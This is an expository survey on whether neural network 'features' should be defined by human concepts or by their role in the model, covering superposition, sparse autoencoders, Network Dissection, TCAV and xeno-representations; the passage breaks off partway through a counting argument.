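# Defining the features of neural networks without reference to human concepts

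## What a feature is and what the dispute is about

In research on neural networks, a feature is a proposed unit of what a network represents or computes with. Typical examples are a curve detector in an image classifier and a pattern of internal activity in a language model that accompanies positive sentiment. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, try to break a network's computation into features because the whole is too large to follow at once. They disagree about what counts as a feature. Under a human-centred definition, a feature must correspond to a concept that people understand, while under a model-centred definition, features are identified by their role in the network, whether or not anyone understands them.

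### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from earlier in the network, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (ReLU, for instance, turns negative values into zero), and passes the result on. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody specifies what any neuron is for. The numbers a layer holds while the network processes an input are its activations. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in an *n*-dimensional space, so researchers speak of directions in activation space. A single neuron corresponds to one direction, the axis along which only its value changes, and a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of one and one part of another, corresponds to a different direction.

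In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compared studying a trained network to reverse engineering a compiled program without its source code. The weights are like the program's instructions, the activations are like its memory, and the features are like its variables. An instruction such as *y = x + 5* means little to a reader who does not know what *x* and *y* stand for. A compiled program no longer has its variable names, so the engineer has to work out how the memory divides into variables and then what each variable means.

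The best-known example of a direction that carries meaning comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". One direction seems to track gender and another royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites this among the findings behind the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions. The hypothesis seems to hold for some features but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation. Its counterexamples include the finding by Engels and colleagues that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

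### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons respond to only one thing, especially in the early layers of image classifiers. If every neuron did, we could find features by examining neurons one at a time. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires both for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

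One explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons, as overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks exploit this. Their simplest case has five features, each with its own importance *aᵢ*, and a network that must squeeze them into two dimensions and then recover them:

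*h = Wx*,  *x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*,  with loss *Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²* summed over the inputs.

When all five features are present most of the time, the trained network represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represents all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours, but the interference does little harm if features seldom occur together.

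In this experiment the researchers chose the five features themselves, so they did not have to decide what counts as a feature. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model. It is also uncertain whether superposition explains what researchers find in these models. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

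The most common tool for recovering a list of features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition of the activations into a weighted sum of directions. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and is a candidate feature. The paper calls these entries features and then examines how they relate to human concepts. That usage is widespread and convenient, but it makes it true by definition that an SAE finds features, while the word "latent" leaves open whether it does.

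Researchers commonly use three techniques to test whether a candidate feature is real. In probing, they train a small classifier on a network's activations to see whether these contain information about some property, such as a word's part of speech. In ablation, they remove a component, or set it to a reference value, and observe what changes downstream. In steering, they add a direction to the activations or strengthen it, and check whether the output shifts as predicted. Probing alone shows only that the information is present, whereas ablation and steering test whether the network uses it.

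A frequent example of a direction with a causal effect is the one Arditi and colleagues identified with refusal. Removing it made a model refuse far less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. The difference between presence and use also matters in practice for SAEs. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Menon and colleagues on formal languages, in which latents correlated with interpretable properties of the input but had little causal effect on the computation. Even when a unit passes the causal tests, its name may fit badly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an internal variable's meaning may only partially match the label a person gives it.

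### Three working definitions

Elhage and colleagues did not commit themselves to a definition of "feature". They weighed three, and later discussions still turn on the same considerations.

The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature. "Contains a cat" and "contains a car" are then features, but so are their sum and difference, which look like mixtures of features rather than features. Olah had made the same complaint a few months earlier about a "car and cat detector", which seemed to him an arbitrary combination, whereas a car detector tracks something important in the data. The definition also fails to capture what had drawn researchers to the subject, which is that the same features form repeatedly in separately trained models. And it would leave interpretability with nothing to disentangle, because a polysemantic neuron also computes a function of the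 input and so would already count as a feature.

A second candidate restricts features to properties that people can understand. This fits the known examples well, since people have words for curves, dog snouts and the colour red. Elhage and colleagues rejected it because it rules out features that people might not understand. Their example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. If its predictions depended on a chemical structure that people at first understood poorly or not at all, they argued, that structure should still count as a feature. The example is hypothetical and fairly mild, since it requires only a structure that chemists would not recognise at first. Olah objected more broadly that human-centred definitions exclude "the possibility of features humans don't understand".

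When writing their paper, Elhage and colleagues thought of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they reliably appear in sufficiently sophisticated vision models. A property that so far appears only in polysemantic neurons would, they hoped, get its own neuron in a larger network, but presumably "cat minus car" never would. The definition makes no reference to people. Elhage and colleagues admitted that it was slightly circular, said they were not much attached to it, and thought it unwise to settle on any definition too soon. It is also unclear whether anyone could apply it to an actual network. Olah preferred to define features as the "independent units" into which a representation can be decomposed, though he conceded that this was fuzzier.

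All three definitions treat a feature as a property of the input, but much of the literature uses "feature" for something inside the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, attribute a good deal of confusion to this double use and propose a distinction from the philosophy of mind between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Writers also differ over which internal components they mean. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits (the subnetworks responsible for particular behaviours) among the things called features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

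The distinction between vehicle and content helps show what the dispute is about. A researcher can find a vehicle, measure when it is active and intervene on it without being able to say what its content is. Under a model-centred definition, that vehicle may already count as a feature, but under a human-centred one it is at best a candidate until someone identifies its content.

### Starting from the concept, or from the network

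The two kinds of definition correspond to two approaches to interpretability. Bereska and Gavves contrast concept-based interpretability, which works from the top down by looking for high-level concepts in what a network has learned, with mechanistic interpretability, which works from the bottom up through neurons, features and connections.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) starts from human concepts. It defined the interpretability of a unit in an image classifier as the unit's alignment with a set of concepts that people had labelled. Bau and colleagues collected images labelled for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. They then compared the regions above that level with the human labels for each of 1,197 concepts, dividing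 the area of overlap by the total area covered by either. A unit scoring above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept. This threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds left the ranking of the networks unchanged.

Network Dissection can find only concepts in its vocabulary. The paper acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept missing from the data set. This happened in the paper's tests, where raters judged whether the automatic labels fitted units that people had already described well. In the last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet, where units respond to objects and parts, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worst there because the data set had too few labels for simple colours and textures.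 People could still describe those units, so a poor score from Network Dissection is weak evidence that a unit is beyond human understanding.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether a representation must be intelligible to people to be useful to a network. They applied a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This mixes the 256 units together but preserves all the information, so the rest of the network could be adjusted to compute exactly the same outputs. The number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80%. They concluded that a representation can discriminate between inputs without being interpretable.

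Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method of *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), doesn't need the fixed vocabulary but still starts from a human concept. After training, an analyst specifies the concept by collecting examples of it. The method uses those examples to find a direction in activation space and measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to that direction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, illustrates this with a classifier that scores how likely a picture is to show a doctor, where the analyst wants to know whether the concept "woman" affects the score. TCAV can answer that kind of question well, but it can't discover a distinction for which nobody thought to collect examples.

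SAEs reverse the order. The researcher trains an SAE without specifying what to look for, and a person labels each latent afterwards by inspecting the examples that activate it and describing what they share. Because a single SAE can yield millions of latents in current models, a language model usually writes the descriptions and a scoring procedure checks them, a practice known as automated interpretation. Human concepts still play a role, because researchers commonly judge even these methods by whether the results receive coherent labels, as Pierucci and colleagues observe. They infer that the published record is not an unbiased sample of what networks represent. This is a fair caution, but it does not show that important unlabelled units exist, and Pierucci and colleagues treat their existence as an open empirical question.

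### A dispute that is still open

Recent surveys still differ over the definition. Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors, and compare them to cells in an organism. They reject the human-centred alternative and define features as independent components of the model "whether aligned with human concepts or not". They call this approach more comprehensive and more future-proof, partly because they expect more capable models to learn increasingly abstract features that people find unintuitive.

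Barez and colleagues, writing two years later, use "feature" for "any model representation corresponding to a human-interpretable concept". Just before this, however, they define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and insist that it need not have a natural human description. Their formal definition of a feature then requires a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, and doesn't mention human interpretability. Together, the two formal definitions give a model-centred account, while the running text gives a human-centred one. The human-centred wording may simply reflect the fact that most interpretability research, as they note, deals with concepts that people readily understand.

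The human-centred usage is common elsewhere. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes features as "any interpretable properties or characteristics encoded in neurons", and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes them as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts.

The same object can count as a feature under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose the refusal direction turned out to consist of several independent parts, such as one for weapons and one for medical advice. It would still predict and influence refusal, so Barez and colleagues could still call it a feature, but Bereska and Gavves would have to reserve the word for the parts. Now suppose researchers isolated a component that could not be decomposed further and that reliably changed a model's output, but nobody could say what it responded to. Bereska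 and Gavves would count it as a feature, but *Unboxing the Black Box* would not, at least until somebody interpreted it.

### Three ways of not understanding a concept

Both sides speak of features that people do not understand, and the phrase covers at least three situations.

An unfamiliar concept is one that people have not used before but can state once someone finds it. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a unit that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. Nobody would have thought to look for this regularity, and it has no obvious purpose, but one sentence describes it completely. Other unfamiliar concepts could be more valuable. Barez and colleagues suggest that a network trained on chess or Go may learn solutions its developers never anticipated, and that interpretability could reveal this knowledge.

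When a concept is not yet understood, researchers have measured what a unit does, but nobody has stated its content. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that treats several seemingly unrelated internal states as interchangeable. An experimenter could swap one state for another and confirm that the later computation comes out much the same, without knowing what the states have in common. Pierucci and colleagues call showing that the states are interchangeable "identification" and knowing what they have in common "interpretation". Similarly, biologists have documented combinatorial structure in sperm whale calls, including patterns of rhythm and tempo, but much of what the calls communicate remains unknown.

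An ungraspable concept is one that no person could come to understand, however well it was taught. Examples are hard to give, because anyone who could state such a concept would show that it was graspable. Pierucci and colleagues instead use an analogy from Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?". Nagel argued that people might have complete objective knowledge of a bat and still be unable to imagine what its experience is like. He was writing about experience, which a network's representations may not involve, so the analogy supports only the general idea that one kind of mind may lack access to distinctions available to another.

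These situations are easy to confuse. Pierucci and colleagues write *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. Their subject is the remainder, *M* without *H*. But a distinction that falls outside *H* this year may fall inside it next year, after someone has found the right words, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves list eventual understanding among the goals of their programme. A large remainder would therefore not show that any of it was impossible to understand.

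For the same reason, evidence about one situation may be of little use in judging another. If people learn a concept from a network and can then apply it to new cases, the concept was merely unfamiliar. If every attempt to describe a unit fails, the method of description may be at fault, as it was for the first layer of AlexNet, or the unit may be a meaningless by-product of how researchers divided up the activations. Only causal tests can rule out the second possibility, and even if the unit passes them, we know only that it is not yet understood. To show that people could never understand it, one would have to rule out every better explanation that someone might still devise, and failed attempts to teach it cannot do that alone, however many there are.

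## Whether the definition should mention human understanding

How researchers define a feature affects what they look for and what they count as a result, but it doesn't change the network itself. The arguments about the definition are therefore mostly about method. Some are about the risk that researchers will define features in a way that presupposes the answer they hope to find, and others are about what an explanation is for.

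### Arguments for leaving people out

Many interpretability researchers hope to show that networks compute with features people can understand. If only understandable things count as features, then every feature is understandable by definition, and a unit nobody can describe isn't a feature. This would be true whatever the network contained, so it wouldn't be evidence about the network. To find out whether networks are intelligible, researchers need a definition that allows for features people can't understand.

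The problem is worst in subjects that people understand poorly, as in the AlphaFold example of Elhage and colleagues. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) describes features as "human-interpretable properties that are encoded by model activations", even though the models it studies process antibody sequences rather than text.

Defenders of a human-centred definition can reply that, although they can't usefully ask how many features are understandable, they can still ask how much of the network's computation the features account for. The answer might be very little. Bau and colleagues did something similar when they found that rotating a network's activations destroyed most of the matches with human labels. The reply works, but it depends on having a separate word for the parts of the network, whether or not they match anything. Bau and colleagues used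 "unit". Researchers need a term of that kind, but it doesn't have to be "feature".

Pierucci and colleagues argue from sampling instead. They list distinctions that researchers have found in language models, including gender, grammatical number, location, time, sentiment, truth and refusal. They think it odd that researchers keep finding distinctions people already had, when networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways. They compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien life in a universe with so much room for it.

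Pierucci and colleagues suspect that the literature contains few unfamiliar distinctions because of the methods researchers use. A probe needs examples that someone has labelled. Contrastive methods compare a network's activations on two sets of inputs that researchers choose to differ in a known property. To find a persona vector, a direction that corresponds to a character trait, researchers start from a description of the trait in ordinary language. These methods can only confirm or reject a distinction that somebody already had in mind, so the shortage of unfamiliar distinctions is poor evidence that models lack them. A definition that reserved the word "feature" for familiar distinctions would make the shortage worse, since researchers would have less reason to report anything else.

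However, language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so familiar distinctions should be common in them, as Pierucci and colleagues accept. Published findings might look similar whether models contained many unfamiliar distinctions or few. The bias therefore weakens the case that models contain no unfamiliar distinctions, without showing that they contain any. The bias is also less severe for SAEs, because researchers can count the latents that receive no good label.

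Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise the more general objection that no method is free of human assumptions. Anyone who trains an SAE assumes that features are linear and that only a few are active at once. Some common designs also rest on the assumption that an activation is seldom both small and important. The TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the strongest latents for each input. Researchers make these assumptions partly because they expect the results to be easier to understand. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have studied a network purely on its own terms. Still, assuming that features have a certain mathematical form is much weaker than requiring them to have a human meaning, since a latent can have that form without having a human meaning.

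### Finding a unit before understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that researchers can study a unit scientifically before they can say what it means. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. These make up the set *X = M \ H*, the remainder described earlier.

Much depends on which distinctions belong to *M*, the set that the model represents and uses. There are countless ways to divide a network's possible activations into two groups, and nearly all are arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues prove that an idealised network has more possible divisions than there are finite descriptions, but they do not treat this as evidence about what real models use. To count as a representation, something must vary systematically with some regularity across a range of contexts and play a reproducible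 part in the model's computation.

They also state more exactly what identification requires. Researchers have identified a representation when they can specify how to locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity and intervene on it with stable effects. They can then refer to it by a number, a set of coordinates or the procedure that isolates it. The basic test of causal relevance does not require an interpretation:

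*P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))*.

Here *Z* is the internal variable, *z* is its current value, *δ* is the amount by which the researchers change it, and *Y* is some later outcome. The symbol *do* means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. If the change alters the probabilities of the outcomes, the variable has an effect. Because almost any large disturbance will change a model's output, the researchers should compare this effect with that of changes of the same size in random directions. They should also select the candidate on one set of data and test it on another, since a search through thousands of units and outcomes will produce some striking coincidences.

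The outcome does not have to mean anything either. One example from Pierucci and colleagues is the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*. A unit that reliably raised this probability would pass the test, even if nobody could think of a reason for a model to have it.

A candidate xeno-representation has to meet three criteria:

- researchers can identify it reproducibly across a defined set of contexts;
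- interventions show that it matters to the model's computation or behaviour;
- the available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself remains stable.

No unit is known to meet all three. Pierucci and colleagues give examples, but say they are hypothetical. One is a "syntactic braid", which would track clause depth, word position, punctuation and sequence length together. Changing it would shift all four, though no grammatical category corresponds to the combination. Another would respond to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. People might call this "violated expectation", but the model's grouping could be more exact than that. These examples clarify the idea but are not evidence that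 models contain such units.

The Principal Odor Map, which Pierucci and colleagues cite, is a precedent for the narrower claim that a structure can be useful before people have words for it. The map is a space in which a neural network arranges molecules by smell. It preserves the relations between smells as people perceive them, and it also predicts how receptors, neurons and behaviour respond in distantly related animal species. People have few words for smells, and many positions on the map have no name. But people know that the map is about smell, so its content is only partly uninterpreted.

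The last of the three criteria is the weakest, because it depends on which methods of interpretation are available. Someone using a poor method would find many candidates. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a representation with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. In practice, then, their criteria identify concepts that are not yet understood. This does little to weaken the argument about definitions, which requires only that a concept can be identified before it is understood.

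A better reply is that identifying a representation involves some interpretation from the start. To ablate a representation, for example, researchers must choose a reference state in which it counts as absent. Pierucci and colleagues warn that zero may be the wrong choice and call for a justified baseline. Justifying a baseline is hard without some idea of what the representation is about.

The same difficulty affects the word "representation". Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three conditions, adapted from Harding, for when a pattern of activations represents a property *Z*. The pattern must carry information about *Z*, the model must use this information, and it must be possible to alter the pattern so that the model treats an input without *Z* as if it had *Z*. To test the last condition, a researcher has to know what *Z* is, or at least be able to tell which inputs have it. On this account, experiments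 on an uninterpreted unit could show that it has a causal role, but not yet that it represents anything. Such experiments would be enough to identify a feature if the definition required only a causal role, but not if it required a feature to represent something.

### Arguments for keeping people in

The argument for mentioning human understanding usually starts from the purpose of interpretability, which is to explain networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a scientific explanation answers a "why" question, and that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Good explanations compress what we observe, but compression isn't enough, since a zip file may be much shorter than the original data without making the data any easier to understand. Which explanation is best therefore depends partly on what concepts the person receiving it already has and what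 they want to do. On this view, if features are the terms in which we explain networks, they must be terms that somebody can grasp.

This confuses an explanation with the things it is about. An explanation of rust has to be intelligible to someone, but the oxygen it refers to existed before anyone could explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit and then discover. They also require mechanistic explanations to be "ontic", meaning that they refer to real entities in the model, unlike explanations that may use convenient fictions to make a system easier to understand or predict. Their measure of success, explanatory faithfulness, makes no reference to people. It is how closely the intermediate values that an explanation gives for each layer match the network's actual activations.

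The definition of a feature can leave people out even if explanations are meant for people. The formal definitions in *Unboxing the Black Box* come close to this. The paper defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms", but it defines features as directions in activation space. Under these definitions, human understanding is the aim of the research, and a direction that nobody can translate is still a feature, though the research has not yet explained it.

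A harder problem for model-centred definitions, which pick out the units a network computes with, is that the network may have no single true algorithm to recover. If several ways of dividing it up fit equally well, we can't choose between them by studying the network alone. The choice has to depend on something else, such as which division people find easier to understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that SAEs do not give a unique decomposition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe how Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

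Williams and colleagues think that much of the field assumes, without examining it, that a network has one correct decomposition. They call this assumption the "One True Decomposition". Biologists may study an organism as a system of organs, as cells or as interacting molecules, depending on the question, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition of a network in the same way, by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

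These two cases differ, and neither directly implies a human-centred definition. If two explanations contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the dispute over the algorithmic task may only show that researchers need better standards of evidence. Organs and cells, by contrast, are compatible, and both exist whether or not anyone studies them. Researchers can also choose a decomposition for a human purpose without requiring its parts to match human concepts. An engineer who only wanted to predict a model's errors might prefer parts she could not describe if they gave better predictions.

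Researchers can also choose between explanations without asking how intelligible they are. *Evaluating Explanations* proposes several criteria, one of which is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. It scores an explanation *E* as

*hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)*,

where *Acc(E)* is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and *k(E)* is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score, so that any gain in accuracy would cost at least as much in added complexity. If *k* is the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, people do not come into it. Another of the paper's criteria, conciseness, does let them back in. It measures the length of an explanation relative to a background theory, and an explanation that is short for a chemist may be very long for someone who knows no chemistry. But even this only favours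 explanations that suit their audience, and it does not require every feature to correspond to a human concept.

Finally, one might say that a unit nobody can describe explains nothing. Suppose researchers report that unit 4,107 caused a model to refuse a request but can't say what the unit responds to. They have found a cause, but they have hardly told us why the model refused. The unit may also be an artefact of the method that found it, and a clear meaning would be some reassurance that it was real.

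A clear meaning does not reliably show that a unit matters to the network. Experiments by Menon and colleagues suggest that a unit can have a convincing label and do almost nothing. Causal tests are a better safeguard, and they also work on unlabelled units. Even without an interpretation, researchers may know which inputs activate a unit, which other units it resembles and what happens when they suppress it, and they can use this to make some predictions. However, they lack a way to extend these predictions to new kinds of input. Someone who understands the concept "sarcasm" can judge whether an unfamiliar remark is sarcastic, whereas someone with only a list of past activations has to run the model to see whether the unit activates. This limitation is a good reason to want interpretations, but not a reason to deny that the unit exists.

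### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Whichever definition researchers choose, they assume that people can understand much of what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if some version of it is true.

They start from two sets, the concepts a machine understands and the concepts a human interpreter understands. Some of the machine's concepts may lie outside the human set, though people might still come to understand many of these through effort, translation or better explanations. Alien concepts are the ones that people cannot grasp and that also matter to the model's computation. This class is narrower than xeno-representations, some of which people may learn to understand later.

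Under the strong form of the principle, everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligences is understandable to humans, and under the weak form, most of it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count something as understandable if people could understand it given sufficient time, good explanations, memory aids and other cognitive tools. They draw an analogy with the theory of computation, in which one universal computer can simulate any other. They suggest that minds might be universal in a similar way, so that some intelligences can understand any other in the same "explanatory complexity class".

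Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that they offer no argument that the principle is true, and they call on others to formalise it and then try to prove it. They also leave the complexity class undefined, which is a serious gap. If the class turned out to contain only intelligences that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition, which is the same fault that critics find in human-centred definitions of a feature.

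They argue that interpretability needs the principle because, if most of a model's concepts are beyond human understanding, it is unclear how researchers could explain the model to anyone. They conclude that convincing evidence against even the weak form of the principle should lead interpretability researchers to consider changing direction.

How much would be lost depends on which form is false. If the strong form is false but the weak form is true, interpretability research could continue much as it does now, and most explanations would still be within reach. But nobody could guarantee that the explanations were complete, and the missing part might contain what a safety assessment needed to rule out. This would be a serious loss for researchers who want guarantees about a whole model, but a small one for those who want examples of particular mechanisms.

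Even if the weak form fails too, so that most of what matters in a model is beyond human understanding, some interpretability would survive. Researchers could still use the refusal direction to make a model refuse more or less often. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the reason themselves when they argue that the precision an explanation needs depends on the interpreter's goals, and that crude interventions need less precision than guarantees. The principle therefore looks necessary for explaining most of a network, but not for every useful result.

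The principle matters beyond one research field because Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect machines to acquire some scientific knowledge before people do. If the principle is true, people could eventually learn whatever the machines have learned. Otherwise, they may have to live in a world that depends on knowledge no human has.

The principle also bears on the choice of definition, because it is a claim about how many of the machine's concepts people can understand. That claim is informative only if we can identify the machine's concepts without first checking that people understand them. Those who think human understanding is the whole point of interpretability therefore need a model-centred term to state their own hope.

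### The strong feature hypothesis

A common middle position is to define features by their role in the network and to expect that, in practice, people will be able to understand them. The most ambitious version is the strong feature hypothesis, which combines two claims. The first, a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, is that everything the network computes with is a direction in activation space. The second, an assumption of monosemanticity, is that each of these directions stands for one thing that people can understand in isolation. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe the network completely.

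It isn't clear that any researcher accepts the hypothesis in full, but some plans make sense only if something close to it is true. For example, Elhage and colleagues raised the possibility of listing all of a network's features and checking whether any were unsafe. The list would offer little assurance if it left out part of the computation, or if people couldn't understand many of its entries.

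The two claims are independent. A network could represent everything as directions while many of those directions had no meaning that people could recognise. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times usually keeps a counter, which has a simple and essential role but does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a similar internal variable, people might see no pattern in the texts that activated it. To interpret it, they would have to understand the procedure that used it. Most automated interpretation works from activating examples, so it could report an ordinary variable as uninterpretable.

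The idea of a simple, single meaning is also less clear than the usual examples suggest. "Dog" seems like one concept, but so does each breed, such as "greyhound", so it is hard to say whether a network should have one direction for dogs, one for each breed, or both. A direction's role may also vary with context. In a circuit that makes verbs agree with nouns, a latent might only indicate that a noun is plural, even though the texts that activate it most strongly suggest a much more specific meaning.

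There are also reasons to doubt the first claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule that is not written down anywhere inside it. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because searching many moves ahead showed that the first leads to better positions on average. The choice is explicit, but the reason for it may not be stored in any single place in the system. In that case a label would not help, because there is no separate unit to attach it to. This is a problem for both human-centred and model-centred definitions.

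These objections have limits. The counter in a program is easy to understand once somebody has traced the procedure, so it is an argument for better methods of description, not for incomprehensible features. A program outside the network does much of AlphaZero's search, and a language model may contain nothing similar. Considerable evidence also supports the weaker claim that networks represent *many* important things as directions. This is enough for a researcher who wants to find one example of deception or bias, but not for one who wants to show that a network contains none.

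### Telling the intelligible units from the rest

A middle position drops the claim of completeness and holds that many features match human concepts while others do not. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines this position in the work of Anthropic, whose researchers have claimed that SAEs yield interpretable features while conceding that some features may not be cleanly interpretable. The paper grants that there is "no inconsistency" in saying both, but argues that the position is incomplete without an account of how to tell which features track concepts, how to manipulate these, and how they interact with the rest. The interactions matter because the effect of an intelligible latent might depend on others that nobody understands, in which case we could not predict its effect from its label alone.

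The paper uses a test from Freiesleben to decide whether a part of a model represents a human concept. The part must be active when the concept is present in the input, and manipulating the part must change the role that the concept plays in the model's output. Automated interpretation normally uses only activations, so a label may describe when a latent is active but not how it affects the output. Researchers can check the second condition by steering, but a failure may be hard to diagnose because the label could be wrong, the latent could combine several concepts, or the steering itself could have gone wrong.

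The example in the paper's title shows that "human concept" is ambiguous. The automated label for one latent in the language model Llama 3.1 was "references to coffee", but the latent was active on the letters "coff", so it also responded to "coffin". When the experimenters suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The paper treats this as evidence against the claim that SAEs find interpretable features, since the goal was to find features akin to human concepts, not strings of letters.

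But people easily understand "words that contain *coff*", and with that label the latent would seem to meet both of Freiesleben's conditions. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether a human concept has to be one that people already use or only one that they can state. A definition that requires people to use the concept already would exclude many things that they understand, including any unfamiliar concept they might learn from a network. Requiring only that people can state it makes the definition more plausible, but also means that a unit nobody has described might turn out to have been a feature.

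### What is a matter of words and what is not

Two researchers could agree on every measurement of a unit that neither can interpret, yet one might call it a feature and the other a candidate. They disagree only about the use of a word, so no further experiment on the unit would settle the matter unless it made the unit interpretable. They could end the disagreement by agreeing to speak of "units" and "interpreted units". The choice of words still has practical effects, because a narrow use of "feature" makes it easier to overlook what remains uninterpreted, and a broad use makes it easier to assume that the network uses every SAE latent.

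After settling on their terms, they would still have other disagreements about networks and people, which evidence can bear on. They might disagree about how much of the model's behaviour depends on units that nobody can yet describe, or about whether people could understand those units if given better explanations. They might also disagree about whether different sound methods would recover the same units, and whether all the model's knowledge resides in separable units.

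Restating a claim without the word "feature" is a simple way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. For example, "features are understandable" might become "people can describe most of the units that affect this model's output well enough to predict when those units will be active on new inputs". Both researchers could accept this as a fair test, and the claim might turn out to be false.

The two researchers might disagree about whether their unit represents anything at all, even before anyone can say what it represents, and this question does not fit neatly on either side. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers have long disputed what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Some answers appeal to the inputs that cause the state, others to its effects on behaviour. On either account, the unit could have a definite content that nobody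 had yet put into words. But until researchers settle on a theory of content, the two could agree on every causal fact about the unit and still not know whether it was a concept they did not understand or a mechanism with no content.

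## Theoretical reasons to expect concepts that people lack

Several writers have tried to predict, before looking inside any particular network, how much of what it computes will match human concepts. Some expect a poor match because a network could draw so many distinctions, or because its abilities may come to far exceed ours. Others expect a good match because capable systems learn about the same world as people do, often from text that people wrote.

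### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues make a counting argument. At one layer of a network, the activations form a list *z = (z₁, …, zₘ)*, and *Z* is the set of all lists that could occur there. We can identify each property of these lists with the subset of *Z* that has it. For example, "the refusal direction exceeds a threshold" corresponds to one subset, and an arbitrary scatter of points is another. The set of all properties is therefore the set of all subsets of *Z*.

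A description, whether in words, equations or code, is a finite string of symbols. We could number all such strings, starting with the shortest, so there are only countably many. Each string describes at most one property, so the describable properties are countable too.

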